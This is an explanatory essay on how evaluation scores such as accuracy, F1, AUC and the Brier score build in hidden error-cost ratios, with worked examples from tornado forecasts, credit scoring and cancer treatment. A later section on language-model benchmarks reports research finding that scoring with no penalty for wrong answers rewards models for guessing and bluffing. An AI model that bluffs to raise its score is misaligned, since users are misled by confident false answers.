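# How evaluation scores that leave out costly errors mislead the choice of models

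## Errors, costs and the scores used to choose models

A predictive model estimates something its user does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will default, whether a bridge has a crack, or how much electricity a city will need tomorrow. An organisation usually chooses among several candidate models using an evaluation score, or metric, a number that summarises how well a model's predictions matched what happened in a set of past cases. The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. Metric misspecification is a mismatch between the error costs implied by an evaluation score and the costs that errors have in use. If the mismatch is large enough, the model with the best score costs more to use than another candidate.

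Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. That year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. More than 95% of the forecasts had been right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
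| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections |

Every yes-or-no prediction falls into one of these four cells. A hit is an event that the model flagged. A miss, or false negative, is an event that it did not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag when no event occurred, and a correct rejection is a non-event that the model did not flag. Machine-learning researchers call the table a confusion matrix. Finley's accuracy is the hits plus the correct rejections, divided by the total, which gives 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%.

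The reason is plain once accuracy is split by type of case, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, do:

accuracy = π × (share of events flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of non-events left alone)

Here π is the prevalence, the share of cases that are events. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of Finley's cases, so catching every tornado rather than none would have raised his accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. His 72 false alarms alone lowered it by 2.6 points.

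### Expected cost and the cost ratio

A better measure appeared in the same year. In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. The modern counterpart is expected cost, the average cost per case:

expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm) ÷ number of cases

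Here, the cost of a miss means the extra cost compared with a hit, and the cost of a false alarm means the extra cost compared with a correct rejection. Hits usually have a cost too. For example, a correctly diagnosed patient still needs treatment. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this unavoidable cost before comparing models.

Ranking models requires only the cost ratio, r, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If one false alarm costs one unit, a model's total cost is r × misses + false alarms.

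With r = 1 this total is the number of errors, which is what accuracy measures. Using accuracy therefore assumes that the two kinds of error have equal costs, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) formally prove the equivalence in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*. Finley's forecasts have a total cost of 23r + 72, compared with 51r for never forecasting a tornado, so they were the better choice even for someone who thought a missed tornado only 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

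Expected cost has been available to researchers for a long time, but Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, notes that its general form is rare in the machine-learning literature. Flores and colleagues used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of them, accuracy was the most common score for yes-or-no classifiers, with a share above 50%.

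### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are events and a user can choose between model A, model B and a model that never raises an alarm.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 9,880 | 99.2% | 80 | 3,020 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 300 | 9,600 | 96.9% | 310 | 800 |
| Never alarms | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 100 | 5,000 |

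Model A has the highest accuracy and model B the lowest, below even the silent model, which never raises an alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50, model A costs 60 × 50 + 20 = 3,020 units, model B costs 10 × 50 + 300 = 800, and the silent model costs 100 × 50 = 5,000. The expected costs per case are 0.302, 0.08 and 0.5 units, respectively.

Choosing A for its accuracy costs 2,220 units more than choosing B. Decision theorists call this extra cost regret. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) applies the same idea to rules for finding errors in databases, and divides the regret by the cost of the best candidate. Here the best candidate is B, which costs 800 units, so the result for A is 2,220 ÷ 800, or about 2.8.

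The ratio at which A and B tie follows from setting their costs equal:

60r + 20 = 10r + 300, so 50r = 280 and r = 5.6

B catches 50 more events than A and raises 280 more false alarms, or 5.6 extra false alarms for each extra event caught. If a miss costs less than 5.6 times as much as a false alarm, A has the lower total cost and choosing by accuracy gives the right model. Above that ratio, B has the lower total cost.

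The user does not need a precise value of r to make this choice. A model that flagged every case would cost 9,900 units at any ratio, which is less than B's cost only when r is above 960. B therefore has the lowest cost of the four options for any r between 5.6 and 960. Lombardo and colleagues cite two estimates of r for bankruptcy prediction, one of about 35 and the other ranging from 10 to 50. In that setting, a miss means that an auditor passes a company that then fails, and creditors and shareholders may hold the auditor liable. With error counts like those above, an auditor could choose B without deciding which estimate is right.

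### Training loss, evaluation score, threshold and outcome

When people say a model was "optimised" for something, they can mean quite different steps. The training loss is the quantity an algorithm reduces while fitting the model to data. It usually has to change smoothly as the model changes, and accuracy does not, so engineers train on substitutes such as squared error or log loss, which penalise a predicted probability for being far from what happened. The evaluation score is used to compare the finished models. The threshold is the predicted probability above which the user acts. The outcome the user wants, such as fewer bad loans or fewer deaths, comes only after the model is in use.

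*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an example in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how much the threshold alone can change the cost of a model's errors. It uses records of 1,000 German credit applicants, 300 of them bad risks, and treats accepting a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. The developers train one model and test it on applicants it has not seen. At the library's default threshold of 0.5, the errors cost 209 units. Using only the training data, the developers then find that a threshold of 0.03 gives the lowest cost. With that threshold, the cost on the test applicants falls to 143, although the training method and the model's predicted probabilities are unchanged.

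The library's default split puts 250 applicants in the test set, 175 of them good, so refusing everybody would have cost 175 units. The model cost more than that at the default threshold and somewhat less at the tuned threshold. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend reporting a naive reference like this beside every result.

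They also argue that when the user receives a decision, the threshold is part of the system and should be included in the test. The threshold can affect any comparison, including the one above. Models A and B could be the same model run with a high threshold and then a low one, so someone who rejects B for its accuracy may only be rejecting a threshold setting.

The evaluation score remains a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome, however carefully the user sets the threshold. Ferrer and colleagues say that a score should measure the value that the user gets from the system or the cost of using it. Expected cost comes closer to this than accuracy does, but someone has to supply the costs, which may differ from person to person. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where treatment can cause impotence and incontinence, while the untreated disease may take 10 to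 15 years to become life-threatening. Patients weigh these harms differently, so no single r is right for all of them.

### Three ways a score can leave costs out

A score can omit a type of error altogether. Many tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited tests that work this way, among them GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and the other 30 wrongly, while a second model gets 68 right and 2 wrong and declines to answer 30. The first model wins by 70 to 68 despite making fifteen times as many false statements, because false statements and admissions of ignorance both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes such grading as a reward for guessing and bluffing.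 How much this matters depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, which it might in a pharmacy but doesn't in a pub quiz.

More often the score counts the error but gives it the wrong weight. Accuracy misweights misses whenever r is far from 1. In *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, Camacho (2025) simulates a classifier on sets of 1,000 cases with an event rate of 1%. The classifier makes 112 to 135 errors per set, while a rule that never raises an alarm makes about 10 and so has higher accuracy. When Camacho weights a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the classifier scores better.

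Such results arise because the errors have unequal costs, though rare events make the effect larger. Lombardo and colleagues, who also reject rarity as the explanation, give an example in which 20 of 100 cases are events. A model that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate, and a model with 5 misses and 30 false alarms is 65% accurate. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm (r = 9), their costs are 180 and 75, so choosing by accuracy gives the wrong model. If the two errors cost the same (r = 1), the costs are 20 and 35, and the more accurate model is the right choice. Other scores have their own built-in weights, and some count misses too heavily.

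Finally, a score that averages over all cases can hide the few that account for most of the cost. Two fraud detectors might each miss ten fraudulent transactions, worth €20 each for the first detector and €5,000 each for the second. Their confusion matrices may be identical, although the losses are €200 and €50,000. Expected cost with a single r has the same problem, because it assigns every miss the same cost. The user needs a cost for each case, or at least separate results for the cases that matter most.

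Unequal costs per case do not always change how models rank. Lombardo and colleagues simulated a firm trying to predict which customers would leave, and varied how much of its revenue came from a few large accounts. Rankings by average costs agreed fairly well with rankings by actual losses when the large accounts brought in up to about 40% of revenue, or made up at least 5% of customers. The agreement broke down when at most 2% of customers brought in at least 60% of revenue.

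The neglected cases may also come from a particular group of people. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports how well a model detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in subgroups of patients that an algorithm had picked out. The share of true cases that the model caught ranged from 10% in one subgroup to 98% in another, a difference that an overall figure would not show.

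A good average score does not necessarily hide a weakness. AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on average, but several studies had found that physics-based models still did better on record-breaking extremes. Those studies scored single-value forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts that gave probabilities and found that the AI models did better on extreme heat too, with fewer missed records. Evaluating the costly cases separately is right, but it also requires a suitable score.

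### Overfitting, wrong labels and gaming

A score can also mislead when the costs behind it are sound, for example because of overfitting to the test set. If a team trains the same model with fifty random seeds and reports the run that did best on the test data, part of that result is luck, and the model will do worse on new cases. Testing on fresh data reveals overfitting but doesn't help with metric misspecification, because on another 10,000 cases like those in the worked example, A would again have the higher accuracy and B the lower cost.

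Mislabelled data are errors in the record of what happened. Finley relied on reports from about 800 stations, and admitted that there were too few stations to cover the districts and that the reports were incomplete. If nobody saw a tornado, a correct forecast of it was counted as a false alarm. Better records would fix that, but accuracy would still give no extra weight to missed tornadoes.

Gaming a score requires intent. If events occur in 1% of cases, a supplier whose contract pays a bonus for 99% accuracy could collect it by switching the alarms off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A badly chosen score makes gaming easy, but it can also mislead honest people. Finley was not gaming his score, since he forecast tornadoes a hundred times when he could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting one.

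## The error costs that classification scores assume

Accuracy gives misses and false alarms the same weight. Other common scores for yes-or-no predictions also weight these errors, even when their formulas don't include costs. One way to find the weights is to find the threshold that gives the best score, because each cost ratio has its own best threshold.

### The best threshold for a given cost ratio

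Suppose a model gives a case the probability p of being an event. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, meaning that events make up a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p. If a miss costs r units, staying silent has an expected cost of p × r. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + r)

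With r = 1, the best threshold is 50%, the usual software default. It falls to 5% with r = 19 and to about 2% with r = 50.

The formula can give a threshold that is far off if the model is not calibrated. In the German credit example, where r = 5, the formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, but the developers' search selected 3%. Chance may explain part of the gap, since they had only 750 applicants to search on, but an overconfident model would also produce a gap like this because its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. An applicant whose real risk is 17% might get a prediction of 3%.

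Flores and colleagues express costs differently. They charge c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, which gives these conversions:

r = (1 − c)/c and c = 1/(1 + r)

Their c therefore equals the best threshold. The set-up goes back to A. Ångström's 1922 analysis of weather warnings. In that analysis, acting on a warning costs C whether or not the event follows, failing to act before an event costs L, and c = C/L. If gritting the roads costs €1,000 and prevents €20,000 of damage on an icy night, c is 5%. A miss then costs €19,000 more than a hit, and a false alarm costs €1,000 more than a correct rejection, so r is 19.

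The ratios behind the common scores are as follows, with π again standing for the prevalence:

| Score | What it measures | Cost ratio it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are right | r = 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of events flagged and the share of non-events left alone | r = (1 − π)/π |
| F1 | 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | r = 2/F1 − 1 |
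| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random event gets a higher predicted probability than a random non-event | A mixture set by the model's own predictions |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome | Every c from 0 to 1, equally weighted |
| Log loss | Average of −ln(probability given to what happened) | Every value of ln r, equally weighted |
| Net benefit at threshold t | Hits minus a fraction of the false alarms, per case | r = (1 − t)/t |

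### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, which is often hard to defend. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, it equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

People often use balanced accuracy when events are rare. It divides misses by the number of events and false alarms by the number of non-events, so with one event for every 99 non-events, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible, but it depends on how common the event is, not on how much harm a miss does. If a disease became half as common, balanced accuracy would give a missed case about twice as much weight relative to a false alarm, even though the miss would harm the patient no more than before.

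F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of events flagged. Its cost ratio takes a little algebra. In a test set with N events, the hits are N minus the misses. Putting that into the formula for F1, setting the result equal to some value F and rearranging gives

(2/F − 1) × misses + false alarms = 2N × (1/F − 1)

The left side is the total cost when r = 2/F − 1. All models with an F1 of F therefore have the same cost at that ratio, and another model has a higher F1 only if its cost at that ratio is lower. Model A in the worked example has an F1 of 0.50, so comparing it with model B by F1 amounts to comparing their costs at r = 3. Model B has a lower F1, 0.37, as well as lower accuracy, but its total cost is lower than A's at any ratio above 5.6.

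The implied ratio also falls as a model improves. A model with an F1 of 0.1 has an implied ratio of 19. If its developers raise the F1 to 0.5, the ratio drops to 3, even though the user's costs haven't changed. A variant called F-beta lets the developer give recall more weight, but by the same algebra its ratio is (1 + β²)/F − 1, which still depends on the model's score.

The weights that accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy give to errors in Finley's tornado forecasts are not based on the damage tornadoes do. Accuracy weights a missed tornado and a false alarm equally, F1 weights the miss 4.4 times as heavily as the false alarm, and balanced accuracy weights it 54 times as heavily.

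### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows a model's performance at every threshold, so the user doesn't have to choose one. It plots the share of events flagged against the share of non-events flagged as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the model ranks every event above every non-event and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes AUC as appealing because it is objective and needs no subjective input from the user.

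Someone who knows the costs needs only one point on the curve. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows that points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the costs and on how common the event is. In the notation used here, the slope is (1 − π)/(π × r). The best threshold corresponds to the point where the highest line with that slope touches the curve.

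AUC combines all the points, and Hand objected to the weights it gives them. For a calibrated model, AUC equals 1 minus a constant times the expected cost, averaged with c set to each of the model's own predicted probabilities in turn. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease. One calibrated model gives four fifths of the patients a risk of 5% and the rest a risk of 80%, while another gives everybody a risk between 10% and 40%. The first model's AUC mostly reflects its cost at r = 19, while the second's reflects its cost at ratios between 1.5 and 9. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call this "fundamentally incoherent", since how bad a miss is shouldn't depend on which model is being tested.

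Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model, which makes comparisons consistent. But the weighting he recommended in 2009 peaks at c = 0.5, where the two errors cost the same, so it suits a user with r = 50 no better than accuracy's ratio of 1 does. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri disputed Hand's charge that AUC is incoherent and interpreted it differently. The disagreement is partly about how users behave, because Hand derived AUC's weights by assuming that users always set the best threshold for their costs.

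AUC makes more sense when capacity determines how many cases to flag. Suppose a hospital has K intensive-care beds and will fill them all. Each extra patient it correctly selects means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the model that correctly selects the most patients has the lowest total error cost, whatever the ratio between the costs of the two errors. Flores and colleagues prove this and recommend AUC when K varies from place to place, but advise against it when each decision is made independently.

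### The Brier score and log loss

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check probability forecasts of the weather. If a forecaster says 70% and it rains, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, and the score is the average of such errors. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities.

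The Brier score can be derived from error costs. Suppose many people use the same forecast, and a false alarm costs each user c while a miss costs 1 − c, with values of c spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user acts when the predicted probability p is at least their own c. If the event happens, the users with c above p have missed it, and the average cost over all users is (1 − p)²/2. If it does not happen, the users with c below p have had a false alarm, and the average cost is p²/2. Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average expected cost over these users.

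The Brier score averages over hypothetical users with different error costs. Half of these users consider a false alarm worse than a miss, and only about 2% consider a miss more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The score is therefore a reasonable summary for a forecast used by a broad public, but much less suitable for a hospital where every doctor agrees that a miss is far worse.

Log loss comes from the same calculation with extra weight on extreme values of c. In terms of r, the range from 1 to 10 gets the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, and so on without limit. The two scores therefore treat confident mistakes differently. If a model gives an event a probability of 1% and it happens, the squared error is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. With a probability of 0.1%, the squared error would be barely higher, at 0.998, but the log loss would be half as high again, at 6.9. That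 difference matters to a user with r = 500, whose threshold is 0.2%, because they would have acted on the 1% forecast and ignored the 0.1% forecast.

### Net benefit and the case against the Brier score

Medical researchers have a score that uses one threshold at a time:

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. At t = 5% the multiplier is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel one hit. The multiplier is always 1/r, and net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost divided by r. At any one threshold it therefore ranks models exactly as expected cost does. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, usually beside the lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, so a doctor can see at which thresholds the model is worth using.

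*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses net benefit to criticize the Brier score. Its main example is cancer surgery where the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a low threshold for removing them is appropriate.

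| Strategy | Events flagged | Non-events left alone | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treat everybody | 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Among 1,000 such patients, the specific test misses 100 cancers and the sensitive test misses 10. At r = 19, their errors cost 1,940 and 590 units respectively. Yet the specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive test, and treating nobody also scores better than the sensitive test. These scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1, which is unfair to both tests. When Assel and colleagues instead used the share of patients who had the disease after each result, the gap narrowed, but the specific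 test still scored better, with 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

They also compared four versions of one prediction model, all with an AUC of 0.75. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154) but a better net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). A version that severely underestimated risk had a net benefit of only 0.092. AUC did not distinguish the versions because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

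Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds that no clinician would use, and they respond by averaging over only the plausible ones. The two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test has the lower expected cost at any higher threshold, so most of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds that favor the specific test. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average expected cost is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific test (doubling these figures puts them on the scale of the Brier score).

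This answers the criticism for the two tests. The rest of the reply depends on a new simulation of Assel and colleagues' data, which doesn't quite match the original. In the simulation, the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one labelled "underestimating risk", which cannot happen with a proper scoring rule if the labels are right. I would not rely on the finer ordering of those models. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* takes a more cautious position. It recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population, against a forecast that always gives the prevalence, and together with measures such as net benefit.

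### Scores bounded to a plausible range

The bounded Brier score takes little extra work. The evaluator chooses a lowest and a highest plausible threshold and moves every prediction outside that range to the nearer end. The evaluator then computes the Brier score as usual and subtracts the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. Moving the extreme predictions does no harm, because each leads to the same action at every threshold in the range. If all plausible thresholds lie between 5% and 20%, patients with predicted risks of 40% and 90% both get treated. A similar adjustment works for log loss.

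Flores and colleagues applied this to breast cancer prevention. Guidelines often recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, but they disagree on what it should be. An older standard sets it at 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and other authors use 2%. These thresholds correspond to values of r from about 59 down to 32. The ordinary Brier score gives this range only 1.3% of its weight.

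They compared two logistic regressions, one with breast density as an input and one without, and two XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. They modified the training of one XGBoost model to use a threshold of 2%.

| Score | Regression without density | Regression with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
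| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has the worst log loss and the worst Brier score, which is 58% above the others. Within the range that matters for the treatment decision, it has the best log loss and the best Brier score, with a bounded Brier score 18% below the rest. Someone using AUC would have chosen the regression with density, and someone using log loss would have chosen the unmodified XGBoost model.

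This result comes from one dataset, and the published table gives no margins of error, though the ranking held when the authors moderately changed the ends of the range. The poor overall scores still matter for other uses, because they mean that many of the modified model's probabilities are far off. A doctor could use the model to decide who should be offered tamoxifen, but should not quote its percentages to patients.

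### Stating the costs directly

Ferrer argues that most of these scores are unnecessary. The error rate and the balanced error rate are special cases of expected cost, and in other cases the evaluator can write down the costs that apply and average them. Ferrer's earlier *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) does this with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each decision for each true class. Researchers in speaker verification and language recognition already use this approach, as does the US standards institute NIST in its regular evaluations of those systems.

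Expected cost also copes with a test set in which events are more common than they will be in use. It can be written as

expected cost = π × r × (share of events missed) + (1 − π) × (share of non-events flagged)

An evaluator can measure the two shares on the test set and combine them with the prevalence expected in real use. F1 can't be separated from prevalence this way, because precision changes with the mix of cases. Ferrer and colleagues advise against F-beta and the Matthews correlation coefficient, another popular single-number summary. They also call it bad practice to average F1 over several classes, because this treats one decision among many classes as a set of separate yes-or-no problems.

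Nobody knows the costs exactly, including people who use F1, who end up with r = 2/F1 − 1 without having chosen it. A bounded score or a decision curve can represent uncertainty about the costs. Ferrer's argument seems right to me for any decision with identifiable consequences. It has less force for a research paper on a general method with no particular user in mind, where an average over many cost ratios may be the best anyone can do.

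Researchers rarely use such averages, however. In a survey of three conferences by Flores and colleagues, proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference. Accuracy was the most common score at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Flores and colleagues believe that most real uses involve separate decisions and an uncertain threshold, which is where proper scoring rules fit best. This is their judgement, since they counted the scores in papers and not how models are used.

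### Tests that charge nothing for a wrong answer

A cost matrix can have more decisions than classes, and one of those decisions can be to abstain. A language model abstains by saying "I don't know", which most tests score as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Declining also earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds this incentive in four of the best-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten influential tests it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial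 credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

The examiner can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t by setting L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

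This is the threshold formula from the start of the section, with answering in place of raising an alarm. Withholding a right answer forfeits 1 point and giving a wrong one loses L points, so r, the ratio of these losses, is 1/L. If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, L is zero and r is infinite, so the scoring in effect makes withholding a right answer infinitely worse than giving a wrong one.

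An OpenAI article published with *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the models score 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L per 100 questions, so the newer model moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points. It is hard to think of a use in which a false answer does less harm than that. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

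Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether judging models by accuracy would also lead developers to reject a useful safeguard. They had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, compare the two answers and decline to answer if they disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score rose for all four, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5.

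The researchers mainly propose stating the penalty in the question. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects how closely each model's level of caution happens to match what the examiner wants. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last of the four models on accuracy, second with an unannounced penalty of 1, and last again when the researchers announced that penalty. They warn that this was not a controlled comparison between models. They also concede that unannounced penalties have an advantage, because real users seldom say how sure they want a model to be.

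A penalty can also reward too much caution. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found two small models that each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of the test's subjects, but one hallucinated on 30.0% and the other on 58.7%. The first hallucinated less because it declined more often, which is a clear gain. But GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, which limits its usefulness.

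AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the most prominent test that penalises wrong answers. It subtracts a point for each one, and models are told in the instructions that declining is better than being wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, for 36 models on 6,000 questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, at 36%, had the highest penalised score. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

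In September 2026 the test was one of ten in the Artificial Analysis composite index of model ability, so the penalty had some influence on a mainstream ranking. The firm's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. But submitting nothing earns no credit either, so a model loses no points by making a doubtful attempt.

Penalised and plain rankings sometimes agree. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and the penalised score, with Claude Opus 5 second on both, according to Artificial Analysis. By 1 November, the two measures had different leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its penalised score of 46 was third, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about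 22% of the questions wrong, and that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two would therefore tie if the penalty were about half a point per wrong answer. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who will accept any answer with at least a one-in-three chance of being right, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who wants to be surer than that.

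## What forecast error measures reward

Many forecasts are numbers rather than yes-or-no predictions, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or a phone's resale price next year. The forecaster must pick one number from a range of plausible values, and the best pick depends on which evaluation score is used.

Suppose a repair shop will need 1, 2 or 12 spare parts tomorrow, all equally likely. The median is 2 and the mean is 5. A forecast of 2 has an expected absolute error of 3.7 and an expected squared error of 33.7. A forecast of 5 has a higher absolute error, 4.7, but a lower squared error, 24.7. In general, the median gives the lowest expected absolute error and the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. Squaring puts more weight on large errors, such as forecasting 2 when the shop needs 12.

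### Consistent scores

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature always gives the best expected score. For a score S where lower is better, an uncertain outcome Y and a feature t, this means

expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y)

for every other forecast x, whatever the distribution of Y. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Consistent scores do for single numbers what proper scoring rules do for probabilities.

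Gneiting uses a simulation to show what goes wrong when the score and the forecast don't match. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset on each of 100,000 days. The value averages about 1. The statistician knows the process behind the values and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
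|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician has the best score only on squared error. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error because the values are so skewed that each day's median is less than half the mean. If the statistician had reported the median, the statistician's absolute error would have been 0.86, the lowest of all. Gneiting therefore recommends that evaluators either announce the score in advance or ask for a particular feature, such as the mean, and use a score that is consistent for it.

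### Unequal costs and the cheapest forecast

Squared error and absolute error both penalize a forecast that is 10 units too low as much as one 10 units too high. Granger (1969, reprinted 2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, objected that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and will often differ between forecasts that are too low and too high. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, point out that in call centres, forecasting too many calls leads to overstaffing, while forecasting too few leads to poor service. Most studies of call forecasts nevertheless rank models with symmetric scores.

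The simplest unequal costs are linear. Suppose each unit of under-forecast costs r and each unit of over-forecast costs 1, and let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is no higher than x. Raising the forecast slightly above x saves r per unit if the outcome is higher, which has probability 1 − F(x). Otherwise it costs 1 more per unit. The increase is worthwhile as long as

r × (1 − F(x)) > F(x)

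The two sides are equal when F(x) = r/(1 + r), so the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at level r/(1 + r), the value that the outcome stays below with that probability. It is the median if r = 1, the 90% quantile if r = 9 and the 99% quantile if r = 99. The outcome exceeds this forecast with probability 1/(1 + r), which is also the best threshold for raising an alarm.

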